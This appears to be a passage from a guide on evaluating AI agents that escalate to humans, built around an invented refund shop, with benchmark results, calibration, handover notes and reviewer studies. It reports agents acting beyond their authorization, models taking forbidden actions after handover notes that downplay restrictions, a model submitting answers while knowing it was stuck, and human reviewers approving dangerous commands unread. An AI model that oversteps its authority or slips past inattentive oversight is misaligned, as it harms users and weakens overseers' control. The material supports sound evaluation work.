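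One of their checks on the GPT-5 judge has the same weakness. When the judge reported a harmful or forbidden action, they tested whether the agent had made any call missing from the task's list of expected actions. This supported the judge in 155 of 171 cases. But an agent that took a legitimate route the task's author hadn't thought of would also make unexpected calls, so the check can't distinguish such a route from a harmful or forbidden action.

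All-or-nothing grading gives strict criteria more influence on the pass rate. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 runs chose the right venue, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the files behind the decision. The criterion is fair because the user had asked for those files, but the 26% pass rate is a poor guide to how often the agent chose the right restaurant, which was 98% of the time.

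The objection is right about steps that only the test's author expects, but it is much weaker for the company's actual rules. Skipping the identity check looks harmless in the kettle task only because the test customer is genuine, which the agent couldn't have known. The rule exists for customers who lie, so a good outcome with an honest customer is no evidence that the agent could safely skip the check.

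A useful test for a violation is whether the shop would object if a member of staff did the same thing. It would object to a refund without an identity check, but not to someone reading the policy before the order. Some cases are less clear. If a customer writes "please refund my $80", the agent may do so immediately, although the policy requires it to state the amount and get her agreement first. One manager might see a violation, while another might think she had already agreed. The shop has to settle this in the policy, and if it decides the extra question is pointless, it should drop the rule for both staff and the agent.

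## Deciding when to ask or hand over

Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle 32 days after delivery, two days too late for a refund. A manager is allowed to make an exception but the refund agent isn't, so the agent should escalate, which means asking a person for information or a decision, or handing over the whole case. An agent that never escalates makes errors that a person would have prevented, but escalating every case saves the staff no work.

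### Three reasons to escalate

An agent may need a person because it lacks information, lacks authority, or is likely to get the case wrong. A customer can supply a missing order number but can't authorize an exception to the refund policy. An agent that is sure a manager would approve a late refund may still lack the authority to pay it.

| Reason | Change to the kettle task (invented) | Correct response | Basis for the label |
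|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The customer bought two kettles last week and doesn't say which one is cracked | Ask the customer | The agent fails without the fact and succeeds with it |
| Lack of authority | The customer writes 32 days after delivery | Ask a manager | A written rule reserves the decision for managers |
| Low confidence | The customer describes a faint line that may or may not be a crack | Hand the case to staff | The agent often gets such cases wrong by itself |

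To write a missing-information task, the tester removes a fact from a task the agent can already do. The agent must not be able to look the fact up or guess it. For example, if the customer had bought her other kettle three years ago, the agent could work out which one she meant.

An agent's authority to act is easier to label when a written rule covers the case. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models had to choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. Three students who labeled the scenarios agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act at all (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when a written policy settled the answer, the three models tested on such cases scored between 97% and 100%. If two managers disagree about whether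 the agent may waive a return fee, the shop should agree on a written rule before creating the test.

The tester also has to decide what counts as permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) doesn't count questions, however enthusiastic, or earlier approval for different work. By that standard, a customer who asks "Could I get my money back for this?" hasn't yet agreed to an $80 refund.

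An agent can complete its task and still break a rule by acting without authority. In one case from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), the agent posted a reply through a user's account without permission to post. Pochampally reports that agents in that study exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked the user first.

Low confidence is different because the label depends on the agent. The tester can take away the handover tool, run each task several times and see how often the agent gets it right. The labels apply to one version of the agent, so the tester has to repeat the runs after an update. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) says a model is likely to get ambiguous cases wrong, where the available facts don't settle the answer, and also novel cases, which are unlike anything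 in its training data. The shop could look for ambiguous cases among those staff disagreed on, and for novel ones among new kinds of product.

Each escalation task should be paired with a similar one in which the agent should go ahead, such as the same request nine days after delivery. Pochampally shows why with a crude rule that asked for permission whenever certain risky words appeared. The rule agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the result shows only that a high agreement score doesn't prove good judgment.

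Tests should also have the agent do the task rather than judge a description of it. All ten models Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to work with tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of tasks. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

### Counting needed and needless escalations

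Agents A and B had the same success rate but escalated differently. Ten of the shop's 40 tasks require a handover, so each agent should have escalated in 50 trials. Agent A handed over all 50, plus the 40 gift-card cases, while Agent B missed 10 of the 50 but never escalated needlessly.

Two measures describe these errors:

precision = needed escalations made / all escalations made

recall = needed escalations made / all escalations needed

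| Invented results, 200 trials each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed an escalation, and the agent escalated | 50 | 40 |
| Needed an escalation, but the agent acted | 0 | 10 |
| Needed no escalation, but the agent escalated | 40 | 0 |
| Needed no escalation, and the agent acted | 110 | 150 |
| Precision | 56% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 80% |

The share of correct decisions about escalating would be much less informative, since an agent that never escalated would still score 75%.

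Precision also depends on how many requests need a person. If only 5% of live requests did, rather than 25%, and Agent A still handed over the same share of the requests that didn't, its precision would fall from 56% to about 16%. Its recall would stay at 100%.

The last row counts trials whether or not the agent acted correctly. Agent B failed in 30 of those 150 trials, for example by promising refunds that it never paid. The shop had labeled these tasks as ones the agent should do alone. Whether Agent B should have handed them over anyway depends on how likely it was to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

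### The cost rule

Suppose a member of staff costs the shop h per case and always resolves it correctly. An error by the agent costs L, and a correct action by the agent costs nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of escalating = h

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than h, which is the same as

p > 1 − h/L

If h is $5 and L is $50, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If L is $500, the threshold rises to 99%. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should therefore issue the refund when L is $50, because acting costs $2.50 on average, but hand it over when L is $500, because acting costs $25 on average. If an error costs less than $5, the agent should never hand over a case because of low confidence.

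*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) attributes the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for systems that sort inputs into categories. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the rule's threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided the agent's probabilities are correct.

Several of the rule's assumptions may not hold in practice:

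- **The person is always right.** If staff are right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − h/L. With q at 95%, the two thresholds fall to 85% and 94%. People don't always check carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users approved many actions outside their original requests when the agent asked.
- **The costs are known and fixed.** In reality, L depends on the order and the action. The shop can correct a wrong refusal if the customer complains, but it may never recover a wrong payment. The cost of a person also rises if cases queue up and customers have to wait.
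- **The agent can only act or hand over.** It can often ask the customer instead, which costs less. If a question to her costs $0.50 and settles the matter, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure, even for the $50 error.

The rule doesn't apply to authority. An agent that is 99.9% sure a manager would agree to the late refund still has to ask.

Models don't reliably follow the cost rule unprompted. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models yes-or-no predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, with a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model handed over half its cases. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, from the same company. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, but the number of handovers could change sharply if a shop switched models.

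Stating the costs helped. When an error cost four times as much as a handover, which puts the right threshold at 75%, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7% of cases. Telling it the cost ratio and letting it reason for longer raised this to 87.1%. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to write out the calculation, and it made almost no mistakes when given the hint about accuracy. But the model still needed a good estimate of p. Without the hint, it made up a figure and chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases at this cost ratio.

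### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success, so that 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out right. The cost rule needs calibration because it compares p with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the agent overstates its chances by 8 percentage points, it will act on cases where its real chance is only 82%. Each of those cases costs the shop $9 on average, while handing it to a person would cost $5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Their models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

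Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and gives every request a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which requests to hand over.

Rabanser and colleagues measure both properties. For calibration, they sort the trials into bins by stated confidence, and calculate

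Rabanser and colleagues' calibration score = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of trials in bin b and N is the total. They measure discrimination as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. A score of 1 is perfect, and random ratings score about 0.5.

The Brier score combines the two. If c is the confidence in a trial, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

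Brier score = mean of (c − y)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. The Princeton researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

Three more hypothetical agents would each get 800 of 1,000 requests right if they handled them all. Handing a request to a person costs $5 and an error costs $50, so the shop lets each agent act only when its confidence is above 90%.

| Invented agent | Stated confidence | Discrimination | Brier score | Total cost |
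|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% for every request | 0.5 | 0.16 | $5,000 |
| F | 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 1 | 0.19 | $10,000 |
| G | 98% for 700 requests, 38% for 300 | 0.89 | 0.08 | $2,200 |

Agent E hands over every request, so it is no use to the shop. Agent F acts on every request and makes all 200 errors. Agent G is calibrated, since it is right on 686 of the 700 requests and 114 of the 300. It hands over the 300 and makes 14 errors on the other 700.

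The shop could easily fix Agent F's problem by raising its threshold to 98.5%. F would then hand over exactly the 200 requests it gets wrong, at a total cost of $1,000. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a threshold often works as long as the confidence scores rank the cases correctly, but the shop would need a set of graded cases to find the right threshold. No threshold can help Agent E, because its ratings are all the same. A shop that looked only at the Brier score would still pick E, because E scores better than F.

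An average can also hide poor calibration. Across all the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, and its true accuracy was 78%. But for individual types of case, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A shop should therefore check calibration separately for each type of case that matters to it, such as gift-card orders or late requests.

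Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. Princeton's *Key Findings* concludes that testers must measure calibration and discrimination separately. The airline result is more relevant to a refund agent, but GPT-5.5 failed only about 16 airline trials, so its discrimination score probably depends on those few failures.

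The Princeton agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, which is too late to stop a wrong refund. A refund agent should rate its confidence before it calls the refund tool, and the shop should test how accurate those ratings are.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a method called Bayesian self-escalation. Software tracks how uncertain the model is about each token, updates the estimated probability of success throughout the work, and hands the task to a stronger model if that probability falls too low. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In one simulation, where 30% of the failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over fewer cases although it should have handed over more.

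In the only test with real models, which used 257 programming tasks, discrimination rose from 0.51 early in the work to 0.76 at the end. Handing over early therefore saves computing but relies on a weaker estimate. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so handing a task to another model does not guarantee a correct result.

### How many cases the agent should handle

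A higher threshold means fewer errors but more work for staff. Researchers have studied this trade-off since 1970 as the reject option, so called because the model may reject a case instead of answering. They call the share of cases the model handles its coverage. An accuracy-reject curve plots accuracy on the handled cases against the share rejected.

These are invented results for an agent that would get 900 of 1,000 requests right if it handled them all. Having a person handle a case costs $5.

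| Agent acts if its confidence is above | Requests handled | Errors | Error rate | Total cost if an error costs $50 | Total cost if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% | 950 | 70 | 7.4% | $3,750 | $35,250 |
| 80% | 850 | 26 | 3.1% | $2,050 | $13,750 |
| 90% | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | $1,900 | $5,500 |
| 99% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | $2,600 | $3,500 |
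| Staff handle everything | 0 | 0 | – | $5,000 | $5,000 |

As the cost rule predicts, the cheapest threshold is 90% when an error costs $50 and 99% when an error costs $500. At $50 per error, having the agent handle 850 requests instead of 700 adds only $150, so the exact threshold hardly matters. At $500 per error, the same change adds $8,250.

A shop that can't put a price on errors can still choose a threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers minimizing total cost and two alternatives. The agent can handle as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate below a limit, or it can handle a fixed share of cases with as few errors as possible. If staff have time for only 300 of the 1,000 requests, the agent has to handle the other 700, and the shop should check whether it can accept eight errors.

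Agents with the same accuracy can have very different curves, which is why GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 needed such different amounts of human review in Chatrath and colleagues' study.

The shop can also divert some requests, such as gift-card orders, before the agent sees them. Such a filter works with any agent and doesn't need a confidence rating, and its reason for diverting a request is clear. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a separate filter often performs worse, because it can't use information from the model about the request.

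### HiL-Bench

In a real job, an agent often discovers that something is missing only after it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) designed *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* around this problem. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and put three to five gaps into each. They call these gaps blockers, and there are 1,131 in all.

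Information is missing in 42% of the blockers. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictory. An agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass it.

The researchers kept a task only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the answers. They also checked that the gaps appear during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, but 11% when it could read the tasks and not explore the databases.

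The agent can ask questions with a tool called ask_human. A language model plays the person and compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The score for asking is

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

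The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three runs, first when it was given all the information and then when it had to ask for it.

| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved by asking | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
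|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
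| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to ask. The GPT models asked one or two questions per task on average and missed most of the blockers. Claude asked more than four, but on software tasks only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

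Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgment rather than ability. The low recall supports this, but the fall in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time. The simulated person is also less helpful than a colleague would be, since it recognized 91% of relevant questions in a validation test and resolves at most one blocker per question.

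The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it earned a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model improved in precision, recall and tasks solved on 30 new tasks of that type. It also improved, by a smaller amount, on the type it hadn't trained on. Thirty tasks is a small test, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which questions suit database tasks.

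The best newer models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. As of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%, though their margins of error overlap. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper across both types of task, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

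The researchers chose tasks that top models solved about 85% of the time with full information, so the leading agents may have closed most of the gap to that rate. Some of the gain could come from training on the test tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. The ranking also counts only tasks solved, so an agent can raise its rank by asking many more questions.

### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 discourages an agent from flooding people with questions, but it takes no account of what a needless question or a missed one costs. The same formula applied to the shop's escalations can be written as

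F1 = 2 × needed escalations made / (2 × needed escalations made + needless escalations + missed escalations)

A needless escalation lowers the score by the same amount as a missed one. Agent A, with 40 needless escalations, scores 0.71. Agent B, with 10 missed escalations, scores 0.89.

If each escalation costs $5 in staff time and each error costs $50, Agent A's needless escalations cost the shop $200. Agent B's missed escalations cost $450, because each one causes a $50 error but saves $5 in staff time. Agent A is therefore cheaper despite its lower score. Agent B's escalation decisions would cost less only if an error cost less than $25.

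HiL-Bench's own results show a similar mismatch. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks, about 14 against Gemini's 8. These numbers are small, but a company that cared mainly about finished work would have had reason to prefer Claude.

Every HiL-Bench task also contains at least three blockers, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent can avoid asking people for help when nothing is missing. Most requests the refund agent handles have nothing missing.

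Ask-F1 is still useful for comparing models when nobody knows the costs, as on a public leaderboard. A company that knows its costs should count needless and missed escalations separately and multiply each count by the cost of that mistake. It could use the same costs to train an agent. The reward for Qwen3 32B already weighed useful questions against irrelevant ones, though the weights weren't based on any company's costs. In a task with four blockers, a question that found a new blocker earned 0.55 points in total and an irrelevant question lost 0.1, so a question was worth asking if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker.

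## What happens after a person takes over

Precision and recall measure whether an agent asks for help in the right cases, but the customer's problem still has to be resolved after it asks. The refund agent is right to ask a manager when a customer claims a refund for a cracked kettle two days late, but the case can still go badly. The agent may argue with the customer for 15 messages before it asks. It may tell the manager only that someone wants a refund, so he has to ask her for the whole story again. Or its request may join 60 others in a queue, and the manager may approve it unread because he has no time.

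| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to takeover | Time from when the case first needed a person until a person starts work on it |
| Completeness of the handover note | Share of the required facts that the note states correctly |
| Result after takeover | Share of escalated cases that end correctly, using the same graders as for the agent's own cases |
| Repeat contacts | Share of customers who come back about the same problem within a fixed period, such as seven days |
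| Staff minutes per case | All staff time spent on requests, divided by all requests, including those the agent finished alone |

Time to takeover includes both the agent's delay in asking and the wait for someone to respond. The shop should record them separately, because a better agent would ask sooner but would not shorten the wait, which depends on staffing. In a test, the tester knows when the case first needed a person, which for the late kettle is when the agent sees the delivery date. In live cases nobody has marked that moment, so someone has to read a sample of transcripts to find it.

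Repeat contacts can reveal cases that staff closed without solving. But some customers come back to dispute a correct refusal, so the shop should compare the repeat-contact rate after handovers with the rate for similar cases that people handled from the start.

### The handover note

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things a handover should contain: the original request word for word, what the agent has done and tried, why it is escalating, the saved state of the work, and a suggested next step. Code can check that each item is there and compare the amounts and dates with those in the shop's database. Checking whether the reader understood the handover is harder. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes support products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass on the conversation or a summary of it, and finds no evidence that any of them tests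 whether the reader understood it.

A handover note can mention a restriction but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before it can be sent out. The handover note calls the approval a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document.

The researchers gave 64 weakened notes of this kind to language models, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when each note also included four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. It was 7.0% when only the instruction to stop was left out. These percentages don't carry over to staff, partly because the models were told not to let mere caveats stop them, but the four facts make a good checklist. For the late kettle,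 the note could read: "Do not refund yet. The customer wrote 32 days after delivery and the limit is 30. Only a manager can make an exception. Meanwhile, tell her that a manager is deciding."

Telling the models to check for authorization also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, although the notes were as bad as before. A careful manager could also make up for bad notes, so the shop should grade the note separately from the result.

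The format matters too, at least when the reader is a model. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 take over 739 unfinished tasks. It met every requirement in 52.1% of them when given a structured list of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work, but in only 42.8% when given a prose summary. A length limit had cut off the end of some summaries, but the structured list kept a smaller advantage on tasks without that problem. The model did best with the full history, at 57.9%, though a manager won't have time to read that for every case. The shop could put a structured note at the top and attach the transcript.

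Even a clear record doesn't always prevent repeated work. In two of 114 runs, a model changed a delivery address again although its note recorded the change as done. A refund handover should therefore include the idempotency key, so that a second attempt can't pay the customer twice.

### The Alibaba experiment

The most informative study of takeovers is *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It analyzes an experiment that Alibaba ran on Taobao, its online marketplace, in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent from August 15 to 31, while the others worked without it. The agent handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats, and its supervisors handled their other chats themselves.

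Monitoring software checked the agent's chats for signs of frustration and for requests the agent couldn't handle. When it found either, it passed the chat to the supervisor, who could also step in unprompted. After a takeover, the supervisor had to finish the chat.

Wang and colleagues compared how results changed after August 15 for workers with and without the agent. The paper's tables give changes in duration as logarithms, which are converted to percentages here.

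| Effect of introducing the agent | Standard chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the chat | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Repeat contacts within seven days, in percentage points | +2.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.3 (not significant) |

The agent made standard chats faster, but customers liked them less. It's unclear whether the agent also left more problems unsolved. Within the margin of error, repeat contacts for standard chats could have fallen slightly or risen by up to about five points. When the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

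The chats that the agent did not handle improved slightly. Supervisors switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the agent had taken some of the supervisors' work. A test of the agent alone would not measure this benefit. The overall effects are small mainly because the agent handled so few chats, so the results for standard chats are more relevant to a company planning to give its agent most of the work.

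### Technical and emotional escalations

Supervisors took over about 65% of the agent's chats. Wang and colleagues sorted the chats by type of escalation and compared each one with a similar chat from a worker who had no agent.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
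| Software escalated because of frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Technical escalations took longer but maintained the quality of service. Emotional escalations took longer still, and customers were less satisfied and more likely to come back. Most surprisingly, customers rated the chats that nobody took over almost as badly, even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the way the agent communicated. These chats account for more than half of the total fall in ratings, so better takeovers would have prevented only part of it.

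Random assignment shows that the agent caused the overall changes in standard and other chats, but not that it caused the differences between types of escalation, because customers didn't become angry at random. The researchers matched chats on 12 variables, including the kind of problem, the customer's history, and the tone and urgency of her first message, but matching can't account for what comes up later. For example, a customer might open politely and then learn that the rules don't allow her refund. She might have been just as angry with a person, but her match may be someone who opened politely and got the refund. Some of the 0.93-point gap could come from differences like this. The chats that nobody took over probably have the opposite bias, since they were the ones that went smoothly, so selection is less likely to explain their low ratings.

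Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after frustration had built up, while supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so earlier and got better results. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters. This is plausible, but supervisors may have chosen chats they thought they could save. Alibaba could test whether intervening earlier helps by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a takeover.

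Supervisors also put less effort into emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations, and a language model rated them proactive in 44.4% of emotional chats, compared with 57.5% of technical ones. They showed about as much empathy in both types of chat. Wang and colleagues think supervisors gave up on chats that looked lost. The pay rules may have contributed, because standard chats paid by volume alone, while other chats also earned a bonus for quality. But workers without the agent had the same pay rules, so pay alone can't explain the lower ratings.

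Alibaba built this agent in May 2024, and a current one would probably hand over far fewer standard chats. Customers might still not rate it much higher if they simply disliked talking to software.

### How many staff the escalations need

Suppose the refund agent's shop grows to 1,000 cases a day. The agent escalates 15% of them, and each takes a person six minutes.

staff hours = cases × share escalated × minutes per escalated case / 60 = 1,000 × 0.15 × 6 / 60 = 15

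The shop needs 20 hours if poor handover notes add two minutes to each case, or 65 hours if the agent escalates 65% of cases, as Alibaba's did.

Two people working eight hours each can fall behind even though their 16 hours exceed the original 15 hours of work, because cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than six minutes. If arrivals and handling times both vary at random and unfinished cases carry over to the next day, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 44 minutes of working time. With three people, the average wait is about two minutes. The shop therefore needs the third person, even though each of the three would be idle for more than a third of the day. If it had only two and a slightly stricter threshold for acting alone raised escalations from 15% to 16%, the work would fill all 16 hours and the queue would keep growing.

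### Whether people read what they approve

Some escalations need only a yes or no, such as when the agent proposes a late refund and waits for the manager to approve or reject it. Most evidence on how carefully people review such requests comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. In a separate experiment, a research vendor replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, though the company was arguing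 for the reviewer's use. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files or money may do better.

The same users did reject 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often than other requests and explain what the agent intends to do.

People outside software also approve many agent actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved 40.3% of these unrequested actions. Some approvals were reasonable, since most people might welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved. But 12 let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. Participants spent an average of 142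 seconds on the whole day, or about eight seconds per action. Another group set rules in advance and saw 11 requests on average, yet blocked fewer unrequested actions, so reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

Many programmers admit to approving permission requests out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about these requests. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

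A person who reads an agent's work carefully may still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily noticed errors that made a test fail but often missed errors that passed the tests, and they were still highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. An organization therefore can't judge its reviewers' accuracy by their speed or confidence.

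Experienced users often supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in at that point works better for code, which a programmer can often restore, than for a refund that has already gone out. The data don't show whether users stepped in soon enough.

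The wording of a request also affects what a reviewer can catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the approval process contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). The refund agent should therefore write "Refund $80 on order 5512, two days past the limit" in its request, not just show the tool call.

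The shop can test its reviewers by slipping wrong requests into their queue, with the payments blocked, and counting how many they catch early and late in a shift. The result could change the case for human approval as a stage of deployment. If staff caught only 13.6% of Agent B's 200 errors, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught, about 173 would get through instead of the 20 in the earlier example.

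## Progress within a run and across versions

Under pass-or-fail grading, a refund agent that doesn't send the final message gets the same grade as one that never finds the order. Testers distinguish them by measuring progress within a run, which is how much of the task the agent has done after each step. They also measure progress across versions, which is whether a new version does better than the old one.

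### Milestones

A milestone is a checkable intermediate condition on the way to finishing a task. The kettle task could have five:

- The agent has found the order.
- It has read the rule on damaged goods.
- Its latest offer is $80, and the customer has agreed to it.
- The order has exactly one refund, for $80.
- The agent's last message confirms the refund and gives the correct total.

Progress after step t is the share of milestones that hold at that point:

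P(t) = milestones that hold after step t / all milestones

| Progress in four invented runs | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | – | – |
| Stall | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Lost ground | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Failure to stop | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

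In the stalled run, the agent repeatedly looks up the policy, and the flat curve shows a programmer where to start reading the transcript. In the run with lost ground, the agent offers $60 by mistake at step 4 and needs the customer's agreement again, but the run still passes. In the last row, the agent finishes at step 5 and then issues a second refund, which makes the message confirming $80 wrong.

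Early measures of progress couldn't show the last two problems. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a progress rate because most models of the time almost never finished the harder tasks, which made their success rates hard to tell apart. The task of putting a clean egg in the microwave, for example, had four subgoals worth 25% each: opening the fridge, taking out the egg, washing it and putting it in the microwave. But the progress rate is the highest share reached so far, so it can never fall and would stay at 100% for the agent that paid twice.

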